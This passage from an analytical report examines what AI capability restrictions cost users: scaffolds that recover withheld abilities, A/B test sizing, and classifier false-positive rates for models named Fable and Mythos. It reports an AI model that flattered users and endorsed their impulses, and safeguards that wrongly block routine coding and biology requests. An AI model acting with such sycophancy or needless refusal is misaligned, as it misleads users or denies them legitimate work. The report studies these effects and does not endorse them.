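These designs are only a few years old. Most agents descend from ReAct (2023). *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes how a ReAct model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, while the surrounding software runs each call and adds the result to the conversation. MemGPT (2023, now called Letta) moves information between the model's limited working space and a larger store, an idea borrowed from operating systems. Mem0 and Zep followed in 2025. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) argues that Letta, Mem0 and Zep all assume the model will heed whatever the store retrieves, and that this assumption fails over long sessions.

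### The recovered share

The recovered share is the part of a restriction's performance loss that a scaffold gives back:

ρ = (S − L) / (U − L)

L is the restricted model's score, S is its score with the scaffold, and U is the unrestricted model's score.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant with built-in memory completes 80 of a company's 100 follow-up tasks. It completes 50 with memory off, and 71 when an outside memory store is added. The recovered share is 21 of the 30 lost tasks, or 70 percent. If each task is worth $10, switching memory off costs the company $300 and the store recovers $210 of that. If the store costs $60 to run, R is $210 minus $60, or $150, and the company is still $150 worse off than with built-in memory.

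Few published tests have all three scores. Microsoft's STATE-Bench, for example, launched with a no-memory baseline and an invitation to plug in outside memory systems. When one score is missing, the other two can still bound the share.

### Stored facts

Facts should be the easiest thing to replace, because a database can hold them as well as a model can. *IFCMemoryBench* (Du, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions about building projects, which require an agent to combine a digital model of a building with facts the user mentioned in earlier chats. The agent fully answered none of the 143 questions without memory, 32.4 percent with the memory tool Mem0, and 83.2 percent with all the user's earlier messages in the prompt.

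That gives a recovered share of 39 percent, but the comparison is unfair to Mem0, which also had to read the assistant's replies even though the researchers had put all the needed facts in the user's messages. The best store recovered 65 percent when both methods had only the user's messages. The share was 73 percent when both also had the replies, mainly because the extra text cut the full-history score to 44.1 percent.

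The table adds results from three other studies. None of them includes a score for a model without memory, so the shares assume that this score would be zero. If it would be above zero, the true share is lower wherever the store scores below the full history, and higher wherever the store scores above it.

| Test and memory system | No memory | Outside memory | Full history | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
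| Building questions, user messages only | 0.0 | 54.4 | 83.2 | 65% |
| Building questions, with assistant's replies | 0.0 | 32.4 | 44.1 | 73% |
| LongMemEval, Mem0 | – | 49.0 | 82.4 | at most 59% |
| LoCoMo, Mem0 | – | 57.7 | 92.9 | at most 62% |
| Changing data, best memory system | – | 48.3 | 79.8 | at most 60% |
| Changing data, keyword search | – | 58.3 | 79.8 | at most 73% |
| LongMemEval, ENGRAM | – | 83.6 | 73.2 | at least 114% |

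The Mem0 scores on LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two tests of recall from long conversations, come from *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026). In *Less Context, More Accuracy*, Wang (2026) built ENGRAM, which scored higher than the full history while using about an eighth of the tokens. The two studies used different models and judges, but the design of the memory stores probably matters too. Mem0 reduced about 100,000 tokens of conversation to 2,900 tokens of short facts, while ENGRAM also retrieved summaries and passages of the original text. Wang noticed during development that facts alone lose details some questions need.

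Full history only approximates the unrestricted product. A developer's own memory feature also has to select and compress, so it might score well below full history. In that case, an outside store would recover a larger share of the gap between the restricted and unrestricted products than the table suggests.

*MemDerive* (2026) tested memory systems on changing data. On one kind of question, they were right 73 to 93 percent of the time when the answer depended on a single event, but only 15 to 27 percent of the time when it depended on ten or more. Such a system can easily return a customer's address, but it is much worse at working out the current state of an order after a dozen changes.

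Text also seems able to supply much of a model's useful self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would drop a correct answer under pressure. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their real behaviour. Showing a model its own measured record raised this to 0.19, and a different model with the same record reached 0.28. So the useful information was in the record, which anyone can paste into a prompt. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier work with contrary evidence, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that behaviour. Neither result gives a recovered share, because nobody compared these models with versions that lacked self-knowledge.

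### Long tasks

Loops work very well when a long job splits into independent pieces. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions about collections of 1,000 documents, totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone scored zero because the input did not fit. With the loop it scored 91.3 percent, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. No model could read the whole input at once, so there is no unrestricted score for comparison, but such a score could not exceed 100 percent, so the loop recovered at least 91 percent of it. However, a small model, Qwen3-8B, did poorly with the loop until the team gave it extra training, and *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that on shorter inputs the loop mostly did worse than the plain model.

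Work in which each step depends on the last is harder to split. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of linked tasks, with each task in a new session. On a web-search chain, a small OpenAI model solved 6 percent with its full history in the prompt and 28 percent with keyword search over that history. On group travel planning, where each new traveller's wishes refer to earlier bookings, no method produced a complete solution. Success fell with each further step under every method, including full history. The travel-planning failure can't be blamed on scaffolds alone, since the model had no long-range planning ability on that task for a restriction to remove.

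Handing work over between sessions also loses information. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a component that shortens an agent's history as it grows, and tested it on rebuilding whole programs. It cut the text that Qwen3.7-Max had to read by 54 percent, but lowered the model's score by 4.9 points. They suggest that the shortened history drops requirements the agent needs later. A project that restarts every morning from a summary would probably have the same problem.

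### Skill in the weights

When a classifier routes a request to an older model, the user loses skill that only the newer model's weights contain. A database can't store that skill, so a scaffold should recover little of it. Comparisons of weaker and stronger models test this, because a fallback also replaces a stronger model with a weaker one.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 87 professional tasks with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions, scripts and reference material that people wrote for that type of work. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed, using the same scaffold throughout.

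| Weaker and stronger model | Weaker alone | Weaker with skills | Stronger alone | Stronger with skills | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.5 | 29.9 | 41.4 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 20.1 | 33.8 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 159% |

The shares, which look high for an ability that scaffolds supposedly can't replace, leave out what the stronger model gains from the same folders. When both models have the skills, the gap grows from 21.6 to 25.9 points for the GPT pair and nearly doubles for the Gemini pair. In those two cases, a company that would have installed the skills anyway has recovered nothing. The Claude pair's 159 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the original gap was only 8.6 points and dividing by a small gap inflates the share.

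The skills were also written by people. When three of the strongest models wrote their own skills, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with none. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) warns that most evidence on skills comes from tests in which someone had already picked the right one for the task, whereas a working agent has to choose from the skills its owner has installed.

A scaffold that makes up for one model generation may not make up for several. In leaderboard figures that Hu and colleagues collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified in a minimal scaffold and 66.4 percent in OpenHands, a fuller one. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64.9 percent in the minimal scaffold, so OpenHands recovered 112 percent of the gap between the two models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists results on the same kind of test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranging from 33.6 to 53.6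 percent depending on the scaffold. The lowest result it lists for Opus 4 or 4.5 is 73.2 percent, almost 20 points above the older model's best.

The clearest exception to the expected ordering is Google DeepMind's *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program for each of a set of text games to check whether its moves were legal. Flash's average reward on 16 single-player games rose from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is a recovered share of 212 percent, though the gap between the two models was again tiny. Flash had been losing partly because it broke the rules. In an earlier chess competition, illegal moves accounted for 78 percent of its losses. Rules are easy to write as code and check automatically, so a program could replace this skill even though it would normally be stored in the weights. Whether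 a tool can replace an ability may therefore depend more on whether someone can write the ability down than on where it is stored.

Much of the skill needed for a long video game is hard to write down. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models struggled with Pokémon FireRed even when a harness gave them maps, navigation aids and information about the game's state, while Fable 5 finished it using only screenshots. This supports the idea that scaffolds can't replace this kind of skill, but the evidence is an anecdote from a product launch, without scores or a matched comparison.

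Stronger models sometimes gain more from scaffolds, although the Pokémon result might suggest otherwise. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that scaffolds would matter less as models improved on a benchmark of general-assistant questions. Instead, the choice of scaffold moved one model's accuracy by as much as 28 points, and the most capable Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions. Hu and colleagues found that stronger models gained less on fixing reported bugs but more on open-ended programming. A developer would therefore have to measure the recovered share again for each new model and type of work.

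### The cap on a user's loss

A user who can replace a withheld ability will not lose more than the replacement costs. For a partial replacement, the loss also includes whatever it fails to recover:

loss = min(V, c + (1 − ρ) × V)

V is what the withheld ability is worth to the user, and c is the cost of the replacement. In the invented example, V is $300, c is $60 and ρ is 0.7, which gives the same $150 as before. If another tool fully restored the ability for $100, the loss could not exceed $100, even for a company that valued memory at $10,000. With several options, the loss is at most the lowest amount calculated for any of them.

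The cost c has several parts, and tokens can be the smallest. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid about 4 cents to store a conversation history of 100,000 tokens and about a tenth of a cent for each question afterwards. Sending the full history each time cost about 3 cents a question, or less when the provider discounted repeated text. Even with that discount, the store became cheaper after about ten questions. Coding agents use far more tokens. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in success, so a poor choice can double the bill for no visible benefit. Outside memory can also slow the work down, and in He and colleagues' tests it raised the average time per task from 74 seconds to between 99 and 133.

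Engineering time probably costs most companies more than tokens do. Someone has to choose the software, connect it, write the skills and notice when it retrieves the wrong thing. If setup takes $5,000 of an engineer's time, a company with 1,000 users pays $5 per user, but a freelancer pays the full amount. The cap on the tax is therefore much lower per user for large organisations, and it doesn't apply to people who don't know that a replacement exists.

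Privacy risk is harder to quantify. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's system sent conversations through a routing company to one model that extracted facts and another that indexed them, then stored the results in a separate database. Each extra service is another place where private information can leak. ENGRAM can run entirely on a company's own machines, which avoids this risk but adds engineering work.

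The other replacement is to move the task to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* reports that security consultant Matt Brown found overly cautious safeguards were pushing him towards his own hardware and other models. He used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to study how the gas monitor on his propane tank communicates. According to the article, this takes suitable hardware, technical knowledge and extra configuration. The loss of capability may be modest for some work. In Li and colleagues' tests, an earlier version, GLM 5.1, passed 58.4 percent of tasks with skills, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 53.1 percent in the same scaffold. A local model also avoids Anthropic's 30-day retention of Fable traffic. Switching to another company's paid service can lower the cap further.

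### What replacement does to the safety benefit

An outside tool that restores a withheld capability may also restore the risk. If a developer withholds memory because a model's beliefs might drift as it learns, an outside store of the model's own notes brings back much of that problem. A measured tax close to zero may then mean that the restriction achieves little, because the people it was meant to affect have already worked around it.

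But the two effects need not be equal. Outside memory is easier to inspect than knowledge in a model's weights. ENGRAM, for instance, links each fact to the conversation it came from and keeps outdated facts on record, so an auditor could trace a mistaken belief to its source. The user holds those records, though, and the developer may never see them. With an open-weight model, the developer can't see the work at all. A restriction can also protect the many people who never install a scaffold, even if it has no effect on the few who do.

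Researchers could measure how much of a withheld capability's effect an outside tool restores, separately for useful work and for the behaviour the restriction is meant to prevent. For memory, they could run the same model through 50 linked sessions with no memory, again with an outside store, and again with the built-in feature, recording the tasks it completes and how far its behaviour drifts each time. If the outside store restored 70 percent of the useful work that built-in memory adds but only 20 percent of the added drift, withholding the built-in feature would be worthwhile. If it restored 70 percent of both, users would have to set up the outside store and would still face most of the original risk.

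## Randomised tests and studies on users

People who run into a restriction may work around it, put up with it or leave. A developer can find out which they do by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, one with the restriction and one without, and compares their behaviour. Random assignment should make people who do a lot of security work about equally common in both groups, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the restriction.

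### Designing the test

A developer that wants to know how a new cybersecurity classifier affects its customers could switch it on for most users and leave a random holdback group on the old version for six months. If the classifier is already in place, the developer can run the reverse experiment and switch it off for a random group. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* lists both among the ways to measure long-term effects, and warns of problems such as survivorship bias, which arises when people who leave early drop out of the data.

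The developer would then compare how many tasks users complete, how often they come back and how many cancel. Task completion is the closest measure of usefulness, but it is hard to observe because a conversation can end when the answer worked or when the user gave up. With a coding agent, the developer can check whether the code passes its tests and whether the user keeps it. Cancellations are unambiguous but slow to appear, especially under annual contracts. When a company pays for the product, a manager decides whether to cancel for everyone, so the developer should assign whole companies to one version or the other, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

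A test of this kind also has a safety problem, since a random group without safeguards will include some attackers. For a restriction on biological weapons, a developer could instead compare a broad classifier with a narrow one that also stops the most dangerous requests. Anthropic could have done this in August by applying its narrower biology classifier to a random half of users first. The comparison would measure what users lose from the extra breadth, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to narrow a classifier. It would not measure what users lose from having any classifier at all.

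### How many users it takes

Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the general form of the rule used earlier to size a memory trial, where n is the number of users in each group:

n = 16σ²/δ²

A test comparing two equal groups needs about 16σ²/δ² users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the usual 5 percent significance level. Here σ² is the variance of the outcome and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The difference between the means of two groups of n users has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance). Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 15.7σ²/δ², and 15.7 is rounded up to 16. For an outcome with two possible values, such as staying or leaving, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the share who stay.

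Suppose that 5 percent of users meet the restriction, and that it cuts the share of them who stay from 80 to 76 percent. Averaged over all users, retention falls by only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points. The test then needs

n = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.002² = 640,000

users in each group. The largest developers can manage this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience in spring 2025 at 500 million people a week, so two such groups would have been about a quarter of one percent of users. With only 100,000 users in each group, a test would miss the loss about four times in five. When it did find a significant loss, the estimate would be at least 0.35 points, nearly double the true figure. A developer's statement that a safeguard had "no significant effect" on retention therefore means little unless the developer also gives the size of the test.

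Most of those 640,000 people add only noise, because 95 percent of them never meet the restriction. The remedy is the same as for the memory trial, which is to compare only the cases where the two versions of the product would have behaved differently. Schultzberg and Ankargren, in *Reduce Dilution and Improve Sensitivity with Trigger Analysis*, who work at Spotify, call this counterfactual logging. With a classifier, the developer runs it in the background for the unrestricted group, then compares the people it stopped with the people it would have stopped. Among them the effect is the full 4 points, so

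n = 16 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.04² = 1,600

The developer still has to enrol 32,000 people in each group to find 1,600 who meet the restriction, but 32,000 is a twentieth of the original number. Deng, Kanai and colleagues (2021) give the same factor as a rough general rule in *Zero to Hero*. With a trigger rate of 5 percent, logging in both groups reduces the variance of the estimate about twentyfold.

To get the effect on all users, the developer multiplies the effect on affected users by their share of all users, which here gives 0.2 points again. Deng and Hu (2015) discuss this conversion in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*. The conversion is less simple for some outcomes. For example, if the 5 percent of users who meet the restriction do 20 percent of all tasks, a 4-point fall in their completion rate lowers the overall rate by 0.8 points.

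The comparison is only fair if the restriction doesn't change who gets counted. Schultzberg and Ankargren report that badly designed filters are the most common reason for mismatched groups at Spotify. This mistake is easy to make with a capability restriction, because a user whom the classifier stops once may never ask again. Comparing individual requests would leave mostly persistent users in the restricted group. The developer can avoid this by counting everything each user does from the first request that the classifier stopped, or would have stopped in the unrestricted group. Both groups have had nearly the same service up to that request.

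Counterfactual logging also assumes that the restriction has no effect on people it never stops, which is doubtful for AI safeguards given the delay and distrust described earlier. A developer with enough users should therefore run the large comparison too. If total retention falls by 0.5 points and the affected users account for 0.2 of those points, the other 0.3 come from people who never triggered the classifier.

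Sometimes the developer can tell who triggered a change in only one group, for example when only that group can opt in to a new feature. Deng and colleagues' method uses earlier behaviour to estimate which people in the other group would not have opted in, and compares them with those who were offered the feature and declined. The feature can't have affected either set, so any difference between them is due to chance, and the developer can use it to correct the main result. In one real experiment, this cut the variance by a factor of 60.

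Outsiders can't run either kind of test, because only the developer can change the safeguards for a random set of users or see what a silently running classifier would have done. A company with trusted access could give Mythos to a random set of staff and Fable to the rest, but few companies have 1,600 affected employees for each group, and employees don't decide whether to renew the contract.

### Product tests that became public

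OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a product test that went wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Before a release, OpenAI tries the model on a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and their patterns of use. The update did well, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings, completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

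Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the test's results in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of this version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This suggests that a less flattering assistant brings fewer people back. Flattery is more a behaviour than a capability, but restricting it involves the same kind of trade-off. Neither account gives the number of users, the length of the test or the size of the difference, so an outsider can't tell whether less flattery would have reduced OpenAI's daily users by 0.1 percent or 5 percent.

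Ratings of single answers may also have been the wrong measure. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. Users may enjoy an occasional compliment but find every answer less believable if the compliments keep coming. However, the backlash came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical, so it doesn't prove that the test misjudged the average user.

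The evidence on later, safer versions of ChatGPT is weaker. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year, but that goal doesn't measure how many users the safer behaviour had lost.

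TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) describes a leaked investor call in which OpenAI's finance chief reportedly blamed lower engagement on content restrictions introduced in early August. Outside data fit that timing only loosely. Apptopia's *ChatGPT slowdown; maybe they should have deployed a Vibe Nano Banana?* estimates that average daily use in the United States fell 27 percent, from 28 minutes on 30 July to 20.5 minutes in late October. Among the youngest adult users, it fell further, from 31 minutes to 18. But OpenAI also introduced a new default model in August, and Apptopia points to rival products released in September. Because there was no comparison group that kept the old rules, nobody can tell how much of the 7.5-minute drop each of these causes explains.

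OpenAI may have had such a group for one safeguard. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the company had started testing a system that sends sensitive or emotional messages to a model designed to handle them with more care. The system switches models for one message at a time, much like a fallback. In the statement, Turley does not give the size of the test or make clear whether OpenAI chose the users at random.

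A related system led to a clearer conflict between engagement and quality. GPT-5 launched with a router that sent harder questions to slower reasoning models. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) cites release notes of 11 December for the router's removal for free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. OpenAI said it wanted to give users more control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, relaying reporting by Wired, cites an unnamed source who said that the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent. It also sent people who showed signs of distress to specialised models, a function that free and Go users lost when the router was removed.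 OpenAI defended the change by pointing to the new default model's better scores on safety tests.

If the source is right, giving people a more capable model by default made them use the product less. In an A/B test that measured only daily use, removing that model would then have looked like an improvement. OpenAI also had a financial motive to remove it, because reasoning models cost more to run, and the reports do not show how much each motive mattered.

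### Studies that measure output

Outside researchers, who can't switch off a developer's classifiers, can still ask people to work with and without an AI assistant and measure what they produce. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) surveys such trials and warns that their controlled settings often lack realism. Programming studies show how much the setting matters. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, finished a task about 56 percent faster, and a field experiment at two companies in which programmers using it completed about 26 percent more tasks.

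*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it. People can therefore misjudge even whether a restriction would slow them down or speed them up.

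METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, using 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and found that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Programmers from the first study now took 18 percent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). New recruits took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who valued their time or their AI tools more highly.

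A trial of a capability restriction would face the same selection problem, because a security researcher who depends on exploit writing has the most reason not to take part. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks, an option METR is considering, stops people from withholding tasks but makes the work less realistic. A developer's A/B test largely avoids the selection problem because users don't have to volunteer.

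The choice of tasks can also hide a loss. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested a purpose-built AI agent with administrators who manage the rules for logging in to a company's systems. The agent raised their accuracy by 48 percent on average, and by more than 200 percent when they had to find gaps in the rules. It helped less with merging overlapping rules, perhaps because the test system had so few rules that people could easily spot the overlaps themselves. A trial made up of such small cases would make withdrawing the agent look nearly harmless.

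Sudden losses of access provide evidence on ordinary work. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal. They subtracted the change in France and Portugal from the change in Italy over the same period, which removes any trend the three countries share. Output, counted as new projects, saved code changes and proposed contributions, fell by 6.4 percent. The number of programming languages people took up, a rough measure of learning, fell by 8.4 percent.

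An earlier study of the same ban by Kreitmeir and Raschky, which Bonabi and colleagues discuss, compared the four days before the ban with the four days after and found no significant overall change. Four days may be too short, because people can finish work they have already planned. The longer study by Bonabi and colleagues is more exposed to other events, since anything else that affected only Italian programmers that month would look like an effect of the ban. The findings on beginners also differ. Bonabi and colleagues found that access helped beginners' output most, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found that beginners' work improved without it.

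Some Italians presumably reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network or used another model, though Bonabi and colleagues argue that this made little difference. To the extent that people did this, the 6.4 percent measures the loss that remained after these workarounds, which is closer to the quantity C in the earlier formula than a laboratory figure would be.

For capability restrictions, the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a better natural experiment, because users lost one model and kept the older ones. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studies it through public pull requests (proposed changes to code) made with Anthropic's Claude Code tool. By default, the tool records the model's name in the saved code changes, and some developers copy that line into the pull request's description. In a check of 200 requests with such a description, the model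 named there matched the one in the saved changes at least 96 percent of the time. If the conclusion in the title holds for Fable, falling back to Opus may reduce an ordinary programmer's output less than the benchmark gaps suggest. But the sample leaves out private company code, and a count of pull requests would not show whether people had attempted harder work with the stronger model.

Apart from the memory trials, no published study appears to have randomly assigned people to the same model with and without a capability restriction. A company with trusted access could run one. Its security engineers would list their tasks in advance, and the company would randomly assign each task to Fable or Mythos. Graders who didn't know which model had helped would judge the results. Unfinished tasks would count as failures.

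Such a trial could detect only large losses. The confidence interval for METR's new recruits was 24 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 6 points. A trial of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 17 percent. It could therefore detect the security firm's 36 percent loss in the value of its work in the earlier invented example, but detecting the software company's 2.3 percent loss would take about 55 times as many tasks.

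### What these measures miss

Engagement can rise when an assistant becomes less useful. Someone whose coding question now takes four attempts sends more messages than someone who got the answer at once. Return visits are also ambiguous, since people may come back because the tool helped them or because their problem is still unsolved. A developer should therefore measure finished work alongside engagement, and treat a rise in messages per completed task as a loss of usefulness.

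Averages can also hide large losses to a small group. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o daily when OpenAI announced its retirement, yet the decision provoked a backlash. If all of them had left, retention would have fallen by at most 0.1 percentage points. Breaking the results down by how people use the product would reveal the loss, provided the developer chose the groups before seeing the data.

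A short test may overestimate the loss from a restriction if people disrupted in the first week later find a workaround, or underestimate it if a company takes months to replace its supplier. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) used diaries and interviews to follow knowledge workers through four days without language models. This method can reveal uses that people had stopped noticing, but four days is too short to learn how they would eventually reorganise their work.

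Even a long A/B test can miss a loss of trust. If the press reports that an assistant secretly weakens some answers, users in both groups read the same story. The unrestricted group may then lose trust too, so comparing the two groups would not show the loss. Surveys before and after the news would help, though they could not rule out other causes of a change in trust.

Users who learn that a topic is off limits stop asking about it, which makes the restriction's effect look smaller over time. Suppose that affected users each make ten blocked requests in the first month and two in the sixth. The developer would record 80 percent fewer interventions. If similar users in the holdback group still make ten requests a month that the restriction would block, the restriction has deterred eight of the ten. Counterfactual logging would count these missing requests, but the developer would still have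 to ask users whether they had taken them to a rival, done the work by hand or given it up.

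## How often restrictions interfere, and with whose work

A developer doesn't need to run an experiment to count how often its safeguards intervene, because its software can log every request that a classifier stops. Anthropic has released several such figures for Claude Fable. They are relevant to p_t, which in the earlier formula is the chance that a restriction takes effect on a given task. But the formula requires a separate rate for each kind of work, and Anthropic's figures mostly average over many users or give only the change since an earlier version.

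### The published figures

At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. The figure came out on launch day, so it presumably comes from testing and early-access customers, who may have asked about biology more or less often than the public did. It includes correct fallbacks (The Hacker News, 2026), so the share of sessions with a wrongly triggered fallback can't exceed it.

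The later figures are all changes. (Cowork, in the last row, is Anthropic's agent for office work.)

| Date | Model | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with a fallback |
| July | Fable 5 | More false positives, no number | Routine coding and debugging requests |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks across Anthropic's products |
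| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer | Blocks on Claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |

In August, Anthropic wrote that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85 percent in its testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, applies the same figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If professional requests made up a good part of the blocks in June and the classifier still stops them, biology fallbacks as a whole fell by less than 85 percent.

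The September figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. The announcement describes it as both 60 percent fewer false positives and 60 percent fewer interventions. Part of the drop came from a rule change, since Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code and Fable 5 was not. A classifier that blocked such a search in June was working as Anthropic intended, so allowing the search now removes an intervention without making the classifier more accurate. The change still helps engineers who want to run these searches.

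A large drop in fallbacks in one area may hardly change the total. Suppose biology causes 80 percent of the fallbacks in a general chat app but only 10 percent in a coding tool. An 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks lowers the total by 68 percent in the app and by 8.5 percent in the coding tool, so programmers would barely notice the change.

The November figures allow a rough estimate of this mix. Help Net Security reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 percent, biology blocks by about 40 percent and blocks overall by about 55 percent. If these were the only two kinds, cybersecurity would have made up about three-quarters of blocks under Fable 5.1, because 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. Fable also has safeguards against copying its abilities and building rival models, so the true split could be somewhat different.

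The two successive reductions of 60 percent can't be reliably multiplied to conclude that 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the original cybersecurity blocks remain. The September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November one covers three products. The September baseline is also unclear, because the July classifier raised the number of blocks by an unknown amount and "the previous safeguards on Fable 5" could mean the safeguards from before or after that change. For example, if there were two cybersecurity blocks per 100 sessions in June and four in July (invented numbers), two cuts of 60 percent would leave 0.32 per 100 sessions starting from the June level and 0.64 starting from the July level.

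The launch announcement gives only an upper limit for all fallbacks together, without dividing them between biology, cybersecurity and the rest, so it doesn't provide a starting point for the calculation either. Users can't work out from the published series how often Fable 5.2 will interrupt a day's work.

The choice of comparison matters here, as it did for the baseline. Anthropic's September system card states that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Users should therefore expect fewer interruptions if they upgrade from Fable 5 but more if they switch from Opus 5.

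### Requests, sessions and users

Anthropic runs Fable's classifiers on every user request, so a longer session has more chances of an interruption. If a classifier fires at random on 0.5 percent of requests, the chance that a session of ten requests includes at least one stop is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

A developer could accurately say that this classifier affects one request in 200 or nearly one session in 20. It interrupts 39 percent of sessions that contain 100 requests, as a long coding job might.

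The figure keeps rising as the unit grows from a session to a person to a company. In the table, each person makes 200 requests a month, in 20 sessions of ten. The last column assumes that the stopped requests all come from as few sessions, people or companies as possible, rather than being spread at random.

| Unit | Requests per unit | Share affected, random stops | Share affected, concentrated stops |
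|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Session | 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| User, over a month | 200 | 63% | 0.5% |
| Company with 50 users, over a month | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.5% |

Real safeguards fall somewhere between the two columns, because someone who asks one question about viruses is likely to ask another. Without knowing how strongly the stops cluster, nobody can convert a rate per request into a rate per session or per user, so comparing one developer's share of requests with another's share of sessions is close to meaningless.

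The September figure measures interventions per session, which is different again. Suppose that 5 of 100 sessions each contain ten interventions, 50 in all. A 60 percent fall leaves 20. There could be four in each of the same five sessions, so that as many sessions are interrupted as before, or ten in each of two sessions. In the first case, a programmer who loses concentration at the first interruption gains nothing.

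Reports about Fable have probably already confused some of these units. Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem* puts the share of queries that fall back at about 0.05 percent and attributes the figure to Anthropic, but the launch announcement doesn't contain it. The figure could be a mistake for 5 percent of sessions, or it could be confused with the 0.05 percent of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If it were correct, sessions would need about 100 queries each for random fallbacks to affect 5 percent of them.

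Products also differ in whether a blocked request gets a fallback. When the API blocks a request without one, the user is worse off, but a count of fallbacks would omit that request.

### Whose work the safeguards stop

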